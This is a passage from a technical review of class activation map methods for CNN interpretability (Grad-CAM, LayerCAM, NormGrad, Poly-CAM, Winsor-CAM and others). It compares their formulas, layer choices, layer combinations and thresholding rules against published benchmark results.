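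Using the gradients' absolute values gave the lowest of these errors, although it treats evidence against a class as evidence for it. Selvaraju and colleagues thought the resulting maps looked slightly worse, and noted that this is a weak test of whether a map separates classes because most ImageNet pictures contain only one. For example, a map that highlights all fur can locate a cat well if the picture has no dog in it.

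The same caution applies to another variant, which lets only positive gradients at positive activations pass backwards through the network's ReLUs. It lowered the error to 59.14% but made the maps less class-sensitive.

### Formulas that keep positions separate

Several methods do not average the gradients. In the formulas below, $x_u$ is the list of activations of all channels at position $u$, and $g_u$ is the list of their gradients.

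The simplest is linear approximation, also known as gradient × input, which multiplies each activation by its own gradient and adds up the channels:

$$m_u=\sum_k g_u^k\,x_u^k$$

The result estimates how much the class score would fall if all activations at that position became zero, assuming the gradients stayed the same. HiResCAM, a later method, uses the same product.

NormGrad, which Rebuffi and colleagues proposed, starts from how a network learns. Imagine inserting an extra layer with 1×1 filters that passes every activation on unchanged. During training, the gradient for the weights of this layer would be a sum over positions, to which each position contributes the matrix $g_u x_u^\top$. NormGrad uses the size of that matrix as the position's importance:

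$$m_u=\lVert g_u\rVert\,\lVert x_u\rVert$$

The norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert$ is the square root of the sum of squares. The extra layer is only a way to derive the formula. When the researchers left it out and applied the method to real convolutional layers, the maps were almost the same, with average correlations of at least 0.94 at every layer they listed.

A norm can't be negative, so NormGrad highlights evidence for and against the class alike. Rebuffi, Fong and colleagues (2019), in *NormGrad*, had already acknowledged this weakness. On a picture of a cat and a dog, their map for "tiger cat" marked both animals. They also showed how the method relates to Grad-CAM at the input to global average pooling, where the gradients are uniform:

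$$m_u^{\text{Grad-CAM}}=\max(\cos(g_u,x_u),0)\;m_u^{\text{NormGrad}}$$

The cosine is positive when the activations at a position raise the class score on balance, and negative when they lower it. Grad-CAM therefore contains a filter for the class that plain NormGrad lacks. A later variant, selective NormGrad, removes negative products before taking the norm:

$$m_u=\lVert (g_u\odot x_u)_+\rVert$$

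Here $\odot$ means multiplying the two lists entry by entry, and the plus sign means replacing negative entries with zero.

LayerCAM removes negative gradients first and then adds up the products:

$$m_u=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \mathrm{ReLU}(g_u^k)\,x_u^k\Big)$$

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues designed LayerCAM to produce reliable maps at different layers, so that users could get finer detail than the last layer offers. *On Thin Ice* uses LayerCAM and HiResCAM for a similar reason, since the animals in its aerial photographs are often small, faint or partly hidden.

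The next table shows the results of applying all five formulas to the fur detector and to the two-channel 2×2 example from the start of the report.

| Method | Cat and dog, gradients [0.6, −0.2] | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | [0.2, 0.2] | 2.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Linear approximation | [0.6, −0.2] | 3.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 | −1.6 |
| NormGrad | [0.6, 0.2] | 3.5 | 1.3 | 0.3 | 1.6 |
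| Selective NormGrad | [0.6, 0] | 3.5 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| LayerCAM | [0.6, 0] | 3.5 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0 |

At the bottom right, where the evidence is against the class, NormGrad gives its second-highest value. LayerCAM and selective NormGrad agree in this example only because no cell has more than one positive product. If a cell had products of 3 and 4, LayerCAM would give it 7 and selective NormGrad would give it 5.

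A drawback of LayerCAM's early ReLU is that it discards negative contributions. At the top right, one channel contributes 1.0 and the other −0.3, and LayerCAM drops the −0.3. If a fur detector contributed 0.3 at the dog's position and a muzzle detector −0.5, linear approximation would give −0.2, which a final ReLU would set to zero. LayerCAM would give 0.3 and highlight the dog.

None of these formulas makes the grid finer. At any given layer, Grad-CAM and LayerCAM produce maps with the same number of cells. *One Size Doesn't Fit All* (2026) attributes both Grad-CAM's coarse maps and its failure to show small or faint features to the averaging. Averaging can obscure a small feature, but it doesn't make the cells larger. Finer cells require an earlier layer, and keeping the gradients separate matters mainly because it may make such a layer usable.

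### Pointing accuracy at different depths

Rebuffi and colleagues tested these ideas with the pointing game on the 4,952 test images of PASCAL VOC 2007. They used VGG-16 and ResNet-50, both trained on ImageNet and then adapted to the VOC classes, and computed heatmaps at several depths.

On ResNet-50, Grad-CAM reached 90.3% at its best layer, in the last set of blocks. At most layers it scored below the 69.6% achieved by always pointing at the centre of the image. The pattern was the same on the harder subset, where the centre scores 42.4%. A heatmap that scores below this baseline is a less reliable guide to the object's location than the centre of the image, though it isn't necessarily random.

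The other methods in the depth comparison did better than Grad-CAM at every layer except the last. Their best results are less favourable to the idea of moving to an earlier layer:

| Method | ResNet-50, all images | ResNet-50, harder subset | VGG-16, all images | VGG-16, harder subset | Where it scored best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 90.3% | 82.3% | 86.6% | 74.0% | last stage |
| Linear approximation | 90.2% | 81.9% | 86.4% | 74.5% | last stage |
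| Selective NormGrad | 87.4% | 77.0% | 86.0% | 72.6% | last stage |
| NormGrad | 84.6% | 72.2% | 81.9% | 64.8% | one stage earlier |

Linear approximation and Grad-CAM should nearly coincide at the end of ResNet-50, where the gradients are uniform. In VGG-16 the gradients vary even at the last convolutional layer, and averaging them should do the most harm on the harder subset, yet the two methods differ there by only half a percentage point. Averaging seems to do little harm where the features are specific to a class, which fits the diagnosis.

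It also means that avoiding averaging isn't enough to make an earlier layer the best choice. Linear approximation and selective NormGrad keep positions separate, yet both were most accurate in the pointing game at the last stage. Plain NormGrad did best one stage earlier, but it scored lower than the others. The pointing game is a limited test of fine maps, though, because it only checks a map's highest point.

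### What separate gradients gain at shallow layers

*Empowering CAM-Based Methods with Capability to Generate Fine-Grained and High-Faithfulness Explanations* (Qiu, Jin and Zhang, 2023) compares Grad-CAM with LayerCAM at three shallower layers of VGG-16. The researchers similarly attribute Grad-CAM's problem to using one weight for a shallow feature map, which can contain both the target object and other objects. One weight can't filter out the parts outside the target.

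In their main test, on 2,000 ImageNet images, they kept the half of each image with the highest heatmap values, blurred the rest and measured how far the class probability fell. The average drop is the mean percentage fall, with increases counted as zero, so lower is better. A second test, on 500 ImageNet images, measured how much of the heatmap's total value lay inside the labelled box.

| Target layer in VGG-16 | Grid | Average drop, Grad-CAM | Average drop, LayerCAM | Share inside box, Grad-CAM | Share inside box, LayerCAM |
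|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fourth pooling layer | 14×14 | 44.5% | 24.3% | 32% | 49% |
| third pooling layer | 28×28 | 72.9% | 27.3% | 32% | 50% |
| second pooling layer | 56×56 | 83.8% | 30.8% | 31% | 48% |

Grad-CAM and LayerCAM start from the same activations and gradients, so the large gaps between their results must come from their formulas. This is good evidence that Grad-CAM's formula loses useful information at shallow layers. It doesn't quite show that averaging is the cause, because LayerCAM not only skips the averaging but also discards negative gradients.

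The second change, discarding negative gradients, can matter by itself. In *Rethinking Class Activation Maps for Segmentation*, Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2023) turned heatmaps from the last stage of VGG-16 into masks and measured their mean IoU over the PASCAL VOC 2012 classes. Grad-CAM scored 25.3% and LayerCAM 26.1%. A version of Grad-CAM that sets negative gradients to zero but still averages across positions scored 26.2%, so discarding negative gradients was enough to match LayerCAM at this layer. On images of industrial surface defects, LayerCAM at the last stage scored 20.5%, below Grad-CAM's 25.7%.

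The evidence that keeping the gradients at each position separate works better than averaging them is therefore strongest for the layers where Grad-CAM is weakest. A user who only uses the last layer has little reason to expect much improvement from switching methods.

### The objection that shallow gradients are noisy

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Relevance-CAM*, blame the gradients themselves. A gradient at a shallow layer has passed backwards through many ReLUs, each of which blocks it or lets it through depending on the image. Slightly different images can switch different ReLUs on or off, so the gradient changes erratically and starts to resemble noise, which researchers call the shattered gradient problem. The review *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026) also lists noise in shallow layers among the weaknesses of gradient-based methods.

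Averaging has an advantage if noise is the main problem. Suppose each gradient of a channel on a 56×56 grid has a useful part of 0.1 plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. Averaging over the 3,136 cells reduces the noise to about 0.009, so the channel weight is close to 0.1. A position-by-position method keeps the full noise in every cell, five times as large as the useful part. Real noise isn't independent from cell to cell, so averaging helps less than this, but keeping the positional information that averaging discards still means keeping more noise.

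Like Grad-CAM, Relevance-CAM uses one weight per channel, but it computes the weight with layer-wise relevance propagation instead of gradients, adding up the channel's shares of the class score over all positions. If using the same weight at every position were the whole problem, Relevance-CAM should also fail at shallow layers. Lee and colleagues compared both methods' maps with labelled boxes on 2,000 ImageNet pictures that ResNet-50 had classified correctly. Relevance-CAM had an IoU of 0.30 and Grad-CAM 0.12 in the first set of blocks, which has a 56×56 grid. Both scored 0.34 in the last set.

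Lee and colleagues argue that shallow layers must therefore contain class-specific channels, since weights that are the same at every position can't create a distinction that no channel makes. The muzzle detector in the earlier example shows how this could work. In one of their pictures, Relevance-CAM separated a zebra from an elephant even in the first set of blocks. Their main measurements are weaker evidence for such channels, because a method can match the box around a single object just by separating the object from the background. In another picture, the map for a magpie at the first set of blocks also highlighted the bird's perch.

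The result also depends on the network. At the third pooling layer of VGG-16, Relevance-CAM had an average drop of 72.3%, only somewhat better than Grad-CAM's 85.4%. Qiu and colleagues tested the same type of network with Score-CAM, which also avoids gradients and uses one weight per channel. It sets each weight by masking the image with the channel's feature map and checking the network's output. On the 56×56 grid, its average drop was 57.1%, between Grad-CAM's 83.8% and LayerCAM's 30.8%. Replacing the gradients therefore helped less than keeping them and weighting each position separately. This favours Rebuffi and colleagues' explanation for VGG-16, though the ResNet-50 results show that a shared weight doesn't always lead to poor results.

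LayerCAM's shallow maps are still very noisy, according to Qiu and colleagues, and its average drop rises from 24.3% on the 14×14 grid to 30.8% on the 56×56 grid. Dong and colleagues are more hopeful about shallow layers, where they see fine detail mixed with noise, even though their Grad-CAM masks had a mean IoU of only 10.1%, 10.9%, 11.7% and 14.0% at the first four stages of VGG-16, compared with 25.3% at the last.

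In *Explainable AI in Speaker Recognition*, Xu, Plumbley and Wang (2026) ran a close equivalent of the cat-and-dog test with sound. They joined recordings of two speakers into one spectrogram, an image of sound frequencies over time, and made heatmaps for each speaker from a 34-layer ResNet. A class-sensitive heatmap should put most of its value on the chosen speaker's half. At the last layer, Grad-CAM put 76% and 80% there, while the method they call LayerCAM, which in their formula is linear approximation with a final ReLU, put 58% and 52%. At the first layer, the figures were 50% and 47% for Grad-CAM and 52% and 54% for LayerCAM. This is only one pair of speakers, but keeping the gradients separate did very little to distinguish them at the first layer.

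The same study also covered the highlighted parts of many spectrograms and measured how much the network's accuracy fell. LayerCAM scored higher than Grad-CAM at the first layer (15.5 against 10.1), and Grad-CAM scored slightly higher at the last (10.1 against 9.5). Xu and colleagues warn that their score favours shallow layers, because fine maps follow the sound closely while coarse ones also include silence. The first layer may therefore not be the best place for LayerCAM, even though it scored higher there.

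Results for Qiu and colleagues' own method, FG-CAM, suggest that shallow maps benefit more from information from deeper layers than from separate gradients. One version starts with Grad-CAM's averaged weights at the last convolutional layer, then passes each cell's importance back to the cells that produced it, layer by layer. Its average drop was between 18.7% and 19.7% on all three grids, lower than LayerCAM's on each.

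## The case for combining several layers

Several other methods, like FG-CAM, combine deep and shallow layers. If the last layer identifies the class but blurs its position, and earlier layers do the reverse, a heatmap should use both rather than a single target layer. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* describes a general shift towards maps built from several layers, but warns that higher resolution can amplify noise if the map isn't well targeted at the class.

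*Combi-CAM* argues for combining layers using a network that predicts where a photograph was taken. The researchers computed a Grad-CAM map after each of the network's 32 blocks. For an aerial picture of Paris, the maps highlighted the Eiffel Tower only from block 22 onwards, and the last one highlighted a broader area around it. Their method enlarges all 32 maps to the size of the image and adds them up. In one example, the network wrongly predicted Paris for a photograph of an Eiffel Tower replica in Madrid, and the combined map suggested that it had relied on the tower and ignored the surroundings.

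The evidence is visual and comes from five photographs. The researchers also argue that blocks 22 to 29 contribute more to the decision than the last block, because their maps have higher peaks before normalisation. But higher peaks don't show a larger contribution, since a broad map with a low peak can have the same total as a narrow map with a high one, and whatever the middle blocks detect has to pass through the last block to affect the answer.

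### Sums and products

The two main ways to combine maps are adding and multiplying. With $m_j$ for the enlarged map from layer $j$ and $\gamma_j$ for that layer's weight, the weighted sum and the weighted product are

$$M_{\text{sum}}=\sum_j \gamma_j\,m_j,\qquad M_{\text{product}}=\prod_j m_j^{\gamma_j}$$

Suppose a map from a deep layer marks an object roughly, while a map from a shallow layer highlights sharp detail both on the object's edge and in the background. The table shows three places in the image.

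| Map | Object's centre | Object's edge | Background texture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep layer | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Shallow layer | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Sum, weights of ½ | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Product, weights of ½ | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.30 |
| Product, weights of 1 | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.09 |

The sum leaves the background at two-thirds of the peak value, while the plain product reduces it to one-sixth. The product behaves roughly like a logical "and", because a place stays bright only if every layer marks it. The drawback is that a zero in one layer erases a place even if the other layers mark it. If the deep map had a zero at the object's edge, both products would be zero there, while the sum would still be 0.45. Zeros are common in Grad-CAM maps because the final ReLU sets negative values to zero.

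Sums have a different weakness, because a map with values a hundred times larger than another's almost entirely determines the sum. *Combi-CAM* adds its maps without normalising them first, so its "unweighted" sum gives the most influence to whichever blocks have the highest values. A plain product avoids this problem, since multiplying one whole map by a hundred makes no difference once the result is normalised.

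### Combining can lower accuracy

Rebuffi and colleagues tested both formulas in 2020, in the same pointing-game experiments that compared single layers. They tried four sets of weights:

- equal weights for all layers
- weights that rise steadily with depth
- the accuracy of a linear classifier trained on each layer's features
- the "feature spread", which measures how much a layer's average activations differ between images

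The table gives pointing accuracy in percent, first for the best single layer and then for the best combination.

| Method | ResNet-50, all images | ResNet-50, harder subset | VGG-16, all images | VGG-16, harder subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 90.3 → 90.5 | 82.3 → 82.6 | 86.6 → 80.6 | 74.0 → 67.8 |
| Linear approximation | 90.2 → 91.2 | 81.9 → 83.8 | 86.4 → 86.9 | 74.5 → 77.4 |
| Selective NormGrad | 87.4 → 88.7 | 77.0 → 79.1 | 86.0 → 86.8 | 72.6 → 74.5 |
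| NormGrad | 84.6 → 83.5 | 72.2 → 70.2 | 81.9 → 81.8 | 64.8 → 64.6 |

Combining layers improved linear approximation and selective NormGrad in every case, most of all on the harder images, which supports the idea that layers hold complementary information. But on the full set of images, six of the nine methods tested did worse with their best combination than with their best single layer, on both networks. Grad-CAM lost six points on VGG-16, probably because its maps from earlier layers are so poor that adding them makes the result worse. It is less clear why Grad-CAM did not have the same loss on ResNet-50.

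The benefit of combining layers also depends on how they are weighted. The 91.2% for linear approximation on ResNet-50 came from a product weighted by feature spread. The same combination on VGG-16 scored 2.9 points below the best single layer, and 6.8 points below it on the harder subset. Feature spread falls in the last two layers of VGG-16, so this scheme gives less weight to the layers that locate objects best. Weighting by classifier accuracy was safer and improved both methods on both networks, but it requires training a classifier for every layer.

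### RefineCAM

Domeniconi and colleagues use the plain product. Their method, RefineCAM, takes a map from a chosen layer $l$ and multiplies it by the maps from all deeper layers in a list:

$$R_l=\prod_{l'\ge l} m_{l'}$$

The maps can come from any CAM method. The shallow map supplies fine detail, and the deeper maps suppress detail unrelated to the class.

The researchers applied RefineCAM to five CAM methods on four networks, using 1,000 ImageNet pictures. They scored the maps with ARCC, a composite measure of their own that rewards small maps as well as maps that mark influential pixels. Higher is better. Scores rose in 13 of the 20 combinations and fell in 7. Some of the results were:

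| Method | VGG-11 | ResNet-18 | Swin-Tiny | ConvNeXt-Tiny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.22 → 0.27 | 0.37 → 0.51 | 0.15 → 0.07 | 0.47 → 0.65 |
| LayerCAM | 0.28 → 0.29 | 0.52 → 0.55 | 0.30 → 0.27 | 0.58 → 0.64 |
| Score-CAM | 0.24 → 0.29 | 0.37 → 0.54 | 0.41 → 0.50 | 0.34 → 0.35 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.42 → 0.37 | 0.51 → 0.44 | 0.28 → 0.19 | 0.39 → 0.36 |

Grad-CAM++ replaces Grad-CAM's plain average with a weighted sum of the positive gradients. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Grad-CAM map by a second, pixel-level map, got worse on every network. Four of the five methods got worse on Swin-Tiny, a vision transformer.

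The first number in each pair is for the method at the shallowest layer, where CAM maps tend to be noisy. The improvements therefore show that deeper maps can clean up a shallow one, but not that the result is better than the ordinary map from the last layer. That map is one of the factors in the product, so the comparison would have been easy to add.

Part of the improvement may also come from the maps getting smaller. In a separate test on 100 images, the researchers replaced the product with the geometric mean, which is the $N$-th root of the same product for $N$ layers. Taking a root doesn't change how the pixels rank in importance, yet Grad-CAM++ scored 0.63 with the product and 0.57 with the geometric mean. The difference must come from the parts of the score that depend on the pixel values themselves, most of which the product pushes towards zero. A pixel with a value of 0.6 in each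 of four maps ends up at 0.13, low enough to fall outside a mask at the 15% threshold that Selvaraju and colleagues used.

Domeniconi and colleagues acknowledge that their method, RefineCAM, can't recover a region that the original maps leave out. If the last layer misses a small second animal in the picture, adding detail from earlier layers won't restore it. RefineCAM can sharpen the outline of what the last layer highlights, but it also keeps that layer's mistakes.

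### A gentler product

An earlier method, *Poly-CAM* (Englebert, Cornu and De Vleeschouwer, 2022), is meant to keep shallow layers from erasing regions that deeper layers highlight. It starts with the map from the last layer and refines it one resolution at a time by multiplying it with shallower maps. Before each multiplication, it divides every value in the shallower map by the average of its block, the group of fine cells that lie under one coarse cell.

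Suppose a coarse cell has the value 0.8 and the four fine cells under it have 0.1, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.3. Dividing the fine values by their average, 0.2, gives 0.5, 1.5, 0.5 and 1.5. If we copy the coarse value into all four cells, multiplying gives 0.4, 1.2, 0.4 and 1.2, which still average 0.8. The deep layer sets the importance of the block, and the shallow layer sets only how that importance is distributed within it. A plain product would give 0.08 and 0.24, dimming the whole block because the shallow response is weak there. When the researchers left out the division, the maps shrank to a few high-contrast spots such as eyes and beaks.

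Like Score-CAM, Poly-CAM weights channels by masking the image instead of using gradients. Its most complete version runs the network twice per channel, once with only the channel's active area visible and once with that area hidden. On VGG-16, it uses five layers with 1,472 channels in total, so each image requires nearly 3,000 runs. Grad-CAM needs one forward pass and one backward pass.

Englebert and colleagues scored the maps on 2,000 ImageNet pictures by restoring pixels to a blurred image, most important first, and then by blurring pixels in the same order. With a good map, the class probability rises quickly in the first test and falls quickly in the second, so they subtracted the second score from the first. Poly-CAM scored 0.46 on VGG-16 and 0.39 on ResNet-50, compared with 0.40 and 0.35 for Grad-CAM.

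They also tested each layer alone with the same channel weights, which checks more directly whether combining is necessary. Combining seems to help on VGG-16, where the best single layer, the last one, scored 0.42. On ResNet-50, the last layer scored 0.33, but the end of the previous stage, which has a 14×14 grid, scored 0.39 alone, the same as all five layers combined. For this network and measure, choosing a better single layer worked as well as combining layers.

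### Winsor-CAM

*Winsor-CAM* adds up Grad-CAM maps from all of a network's convolutional layers, but lets the user limit how much any one layer can dominate. It first gives each layer $i$ a score, which is the average of its channel weights, with negative averages set to zero:

$$\Gamma_i=\mathrm{ReLU}\left(\frac{1}{C_i}\sum_k \alpha_{i,k}\right)$$

Here $C_i$ is the number of channels. Another version uses the largest channel weight instead of the average. Layers with a score of zero drop out. The user then picks a percentile $p$, and the method lowers all scores above that percentile of the remaining scores to the percentile's value $T$. Statisticians call this kind of clipping Winsorization. Finally, the method rescales the clipped scores into layer weights between 0.1 and 1:

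$$w_i=0.1+0.9\,\frac{\min(\Gamma_i,T)-\Gamma_{\min}}{\Gamma_{\max}-\Gamma_{\min}}$$

where $\Gamma_{\min}$ and $\Gamma_{\max}$ are the smallest and largest positive scores before clipping. The heatmap is the sum of all the enlarged maps multiplied by these weights.

Suppose four layers have scores of 1, 2, 3 and 10. At $p=100$ nothing is clipped, and the weights are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 1. At $p=50$ the limit is 2.5, and the weights become 0.1, 0.2, 0.25 and 0.25. At $p=0$ all four weights are 0.1. Since deep layers usually have the highest scores, lowering the percentile tends to shift relative weight from deep layers to shallow ones.

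Because the Winsor-CAM score uses gradients without activations, two networks that make identical predictions can get different heatmaps. In a network like VGG-16, multiplying a layer's filters and biases by ten and dividing the next layer's filters by ten changes no predictions. The layer's activations become ten times larger and its gradients ten times smaller, so its Grad-CAM map stays the same, but its Winsor-CAM score falls to a tenth of its original value. For the layer with a score of 10 in the example, this would lower the weight at $p=100$ from 1, the highest, to 0.1, the lowest.

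The researchers tested the method on photographs from PASCAL VOC 2012 that contain objects of only one class. They turned each heatmap into a mask, using a rule that sets a separate threshold for each map, and compared the mask with the object's outline. The table gives the mean IoU for correctly classified photographs.

| Network | Last layer | Plain average of all layers | Winsor-CAM, best percentile for each image |
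|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 0.390 | 0.428 | 0.468 |
| InceptionV3 | 0.374 | 0.370 | 0.404 |
| VGG-16 | 0.367 | 0.348 | 0.389 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.354 | 0.334 | 0.386 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 0.314 | 0.308 | 0.350 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.398 | 0.280 | 0.391 |

The last column overstates what a user would get. For each picture, the researchers tried eleven percentiles and kept the one whose mask best matched the labelled outline. They intend this to simulate an expert adjusting the threshold, but a user who needs the heatmap to find the object wouldn't have that outline.

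They also tested fixed percentiles, though only on DenseNet-121, and got an IoU between 0.441 and 0.445, still clearly above the last layer's 0.390. But DenseNet-121 is the only one of the six networks where even a plain average of all layers beats the last layer, so a fixed percentile may not help as much on the other five.

DenseNet-121 also puts the last layer at an unusual disadvantage because, as in DenseNet-201, the final convolution produces only 32 of the channels the classifier uses, here out of 1,024. A plain average over just the last dense block, whose layers all have the same coarse 7×7 grid, raises the IoU from 0.390 to 0.425. Including all the earlier, finer layers raises it only slightly more, to 0.428. Most of the improvement therefore can't come from finer spatial detail, and may come from including channels that the single-layer map left out.

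Results on PolypGen, a collection of images from inside the bowel, are less favourable to shallow layers. On DenseNet-121, the last layer scored 0.313, a plain average over the last block 0.341, and a plain average over all layers 0.265. Winsor-CAM with a fixed percentile scored between 0.325 and 0.348. Its weighting protects the map from poor shallow layers, but leaving those layers out worked about as well. The paper also reports PolypGen results for the version that uses the largest channel weight, but these figures are identical to the VOC ones, so they can't count as evidence about polyps.

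### New settings for old ones

The main objection to combining layers is that it replaces one arbitrary choice with several. Winsor-CAM's user no longer picks a target layer, but has to pick a percentile, choose between the average and the largest channel weight, and accept or change the range from 0.1 to 1. Some choice of layers also remains. For EfficientNet-B0, the researchers included only one type of convolution because the others would have skewed the weights. Poly-CAM uses the layers where the resolution changes, and RefineCAM needs a list of layers and a starting point.

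On the VOC photographs, moving Winsor-CAM's percentile from 0 to 100 changed the mean IoU by only 0.004, so fixing the percentile in advance is fairly harmless, at least on average and on the network tested. The choice of layer can have a far larger effect. In Dong and colleagues' tests on VGG-16, Grad-CAM's mean IoU at the last stage was more than double that at the first. The percentile's small effect also suggests that the clipping contributes little. At $p=0$, all layers with a nonzero score have equal weights, and the IoU is already 0.442. The improvement over the plain average's 0.428 comes from dropping the layers with a score of zero.

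Adjusting the percentile for each image is riskier. The researchers found that the best percentile varied a lot between images, and they propose an interface that would let a doctor adjust it. A doctor who doesn't know the right answer can only judge the heatmap by how plausible it looks. In Birchfield's experiment, where the network relied on a white square in the corner, a user who expected to see the car might keep adjusting the percentile until the heatmap highlighted the car. The heatmap would then be more convincing but hide the network's reliance on the square.

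## How the threshold decides what the mask shows

Turning a heatmap into a mask requires a threshold, whether the heatmap comes from one layer or several. Some researchers use a fixed fraction of the heatmap's maximum, such as 15% or 20%. Others tune the threshold on images in which people have marked the objects. Still others argue that results at any single threshold can mislead, so they report results across all thresholds.

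Most of the evidence comes from weakly supervised object localisation, in which researchers train a network only on class labels and then use its heatmaps to find objects. These studies mostly use CAM, but most of their findings should also apply to Grad-CAM at the last convolutional layer, since the two methods produce nearly the same maps in the networks that CAM works on.

### Ten cells and several rules

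Suppose a heatmap has ten cells with the values 1.0, 0.8, 0.55, 0.35, 0.22, 0.16, 0.10, 0.05, 0.02 and 0, and the object fills the first four. Lowering the threshold $\tau$ can add cells to the mask but never removes any, so this heatmap has only ten possible masks, each containing all the smaller ones. A threshold rule determines how many of the highest-valued cells the mask includes.

With $m$ for the heatmap and $\theta$ for a fraction that the user sets, the main rules are:

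- A fraction of the maximum: $\tau=\theta\,\max(m)$.
- A top share: keep a fixed share of the cells, such as the highest 20%.
- A fraction of a percentile: $\tau=\theta\,P_{90}(m)$, where the 90th percentile $P_{90}(m)$ is the value that 90% of the cells don't exceed.
- An image-specific threshold: try many thresholds on each image and keep the mask that scores best on some other measure.

Now suppose the highest value doubles to 2.0 and nothing else changes. Normalisation divides everything by 2, so the values become 1.0, 0.4, 0.275, 0.175, 0.11, 0.08, 0.05, 0.025, 0.01 and 0. The table shows the results of the first three kinds of rule before and after this change.

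| Rule | Cells kept | IoU | Cells kept, peak doubled | IoU, peak doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% of the maximum | 6 | 0.67 | 4 | 1.0 |
| 20% of the maximum | 5 | 0.80 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 30% of the maximum | 4 | 1.0 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 50% of the maximum | 3 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Top 20% of cells | 2 | 0.50 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 35% of the 90th percentile | 4 | 1.0 | 4 | 1.0 |

Both heatmaps rank the cells in the same order, so they allow the same ten masks. Yet the 30% rule produces a perfect mask from the first heatmap and misses half the object in the second, while the 15% rule's score rises from 0.67 to 1.0.

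The top-share mask doesn't change, because it depends only on the ranking. But it always covers a fifth of the image, whether the object is a distant bird or a face that fills the frame. The percentile rule avoids both problems here. The 90th percentile is 0.8, the second-highest value, so the size of the peak doesn't affect it, and the number of cells can still vary from image to image. The 35% works so well only because it suits this example, as 30% did before the peak doubled.

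The range of thresholds that give a perfect mask also halves in width. It runs from just above 0.22 up to 0.35 in the first heatmap and from just above 0.11 up to 0.175 in the second. *Threshold Matters in WSSS* (2022), a paper on weakly supervised semantic segmentation (outlining objects by class), says a heatmap is less sensitive to the threshold when its values are similar across the whole object and there is a large gap between object and background. A sharp peak makes the object's values uneven, and normalisation then squeezes the other values together, which narrows the gap between the rest of the object and the background.

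### Fixed fractions of the maximum

Selvaraju and colleagues used their 15% threshold in the box test where Grad-CAM narrowly beat CAM, with a top-1 error of 56.51% against 57.20%. Top-1 error counts only the network's first guess at the class. When any of the first five guesses could count, CAM did better, with an error of 45.14% against 46.41%. The usual threshold for CAM is 20%. Because the gaps are small and the thresholds differ, the test can't show which method makes better heatmaps.

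A fixed fraction needs no labelled images, and researchers who set it in advance can't adjust each mask until it looks right. But there is no agreed value. *Region-CAM* (Cai and Abhayaratne, 2025) draws its boxes at 35% of the maximum, and a study of radar images from the same year uses 45%.

In that study, *A Multi-Weight Self-Matching Visual Explanation for CNNs on SAR Images*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a ResNet-50 to recognise aircraft and three kinds of ship. They made the heatmaps with their own method, which combines Grad-CAM's channel weights with position-by-position weights and multiplies the feature maps by the radar image. At a threshold of 45%, the box fitted its target well. At 30% it included too much background, and at higher thresholds it covered only part of the target. Across several other images, the best of the three thresholds they compared varied. These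 are a few illustrated examples without accuracy figures, so they show that the problem occurs but not how often.

### Giving every method its best threshold

CAM tends to highlight the most distinctive part of an object, such as a duck's face, and many later methods try to spread the heatmap over the whole object. Their papers reported higher top-1 localisation accuracy. On CUB, a collection of photographs of 200 bird species, accuracy rose from 49.4% for CAM to 62.3% for the best later method, and on ImageNet from 43.6% to 48.7%.

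Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right*, suspected that much of this progress was an illusion, partly because the papers had chosen their thresholds in different ways. One used 15% of the maximum, several followed CAM's 20%, one searched over a grid of values, and one had picked its threshold after looking at a few example images. They re-tested CAM and five later methods:

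- HaS hides random patches of the training images.
- ACoL trains two classifiers together and erases from one the regions that score highest in the other.
- SPG trains extra branches of the network on rough object masks that the network itself produces.
- ADL randomly drops the most active regions during training.
- CutMix pastes patches of one training image into another.

They used three networks (VGG-16, InceptionV3 and ResNet-50) and three datasets (ImageNet, CUB and a 100-class part of OpenImages with labelled object outlines). For each combination, they tried 30 random settings and selected the best on a small set of labelled images, using the same set for every method. The search took about 9,000 GPU hours.

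To take the choice of threshold out of the comparison, they introduced two measures. For datasets with labelled boxes, MaxBoxAcc is the share of images with a correct box at whichever threshold gives the highest share:

$$\text{MaxBoxAcc}=\max_\tau\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[\text{IoU}(\text{box}(m_n,\tau),B_n)\ge 0.5\big]$$

Here $m_n$ is the normalised heatmap of image $n$, $B_n$ is the labelled box, and the bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The threshold is the same for all $N$ images.

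For datasets with labelled outlines, they used pixel average precision (PxAP). At each threshold, precision is the share of highlighted pixels that lie on an object, and recall is the share of object pixels that the mask highlights, both counted over all images together. PxAP is the area under the curve of precision against recall:

$$\text{PxAP}=\sum_l \text{Prec}(\tau_l)\,\big(\text{Rec}(\tau_l)-\text{Rec}(\tau_{l-1})\big)$$

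The sum runs from the highest threshold to the lowest. Evaluated alone, the ten-cell heatmap scores a perfect 1, whether or not its peak is doubled, because all four object cells rank above every background cell.

The table gives CAM's scores and each later method's difference from CAM in percentage points, averaged over the three networks. ImageNet and CUB use MaxBoxAcc, and OpenImages uses PxAP. The last two rows give scores for comparison.

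| Method | ImageNet | CUB | OpenImages | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAM | 63.5 | 68.8 | 59.1 | 63.8 |
| HaS | −0.1 | +1.9 | −1.3 | +0.2 |
| ACoL | −1.4 | −0.6 | −0.7 | −0.9 |
| SPG | 0.0 | −2.8 | −0.5 | −1.1 |
| ADL | −1.4 | +2.0 | −0.9 | −0.1 |
| CutMix | +0.3 | −0.4 | +0.4 | +0.1 |
| Always the image centre | 52.5 | 59.7 | 45.8 | 52.3 |
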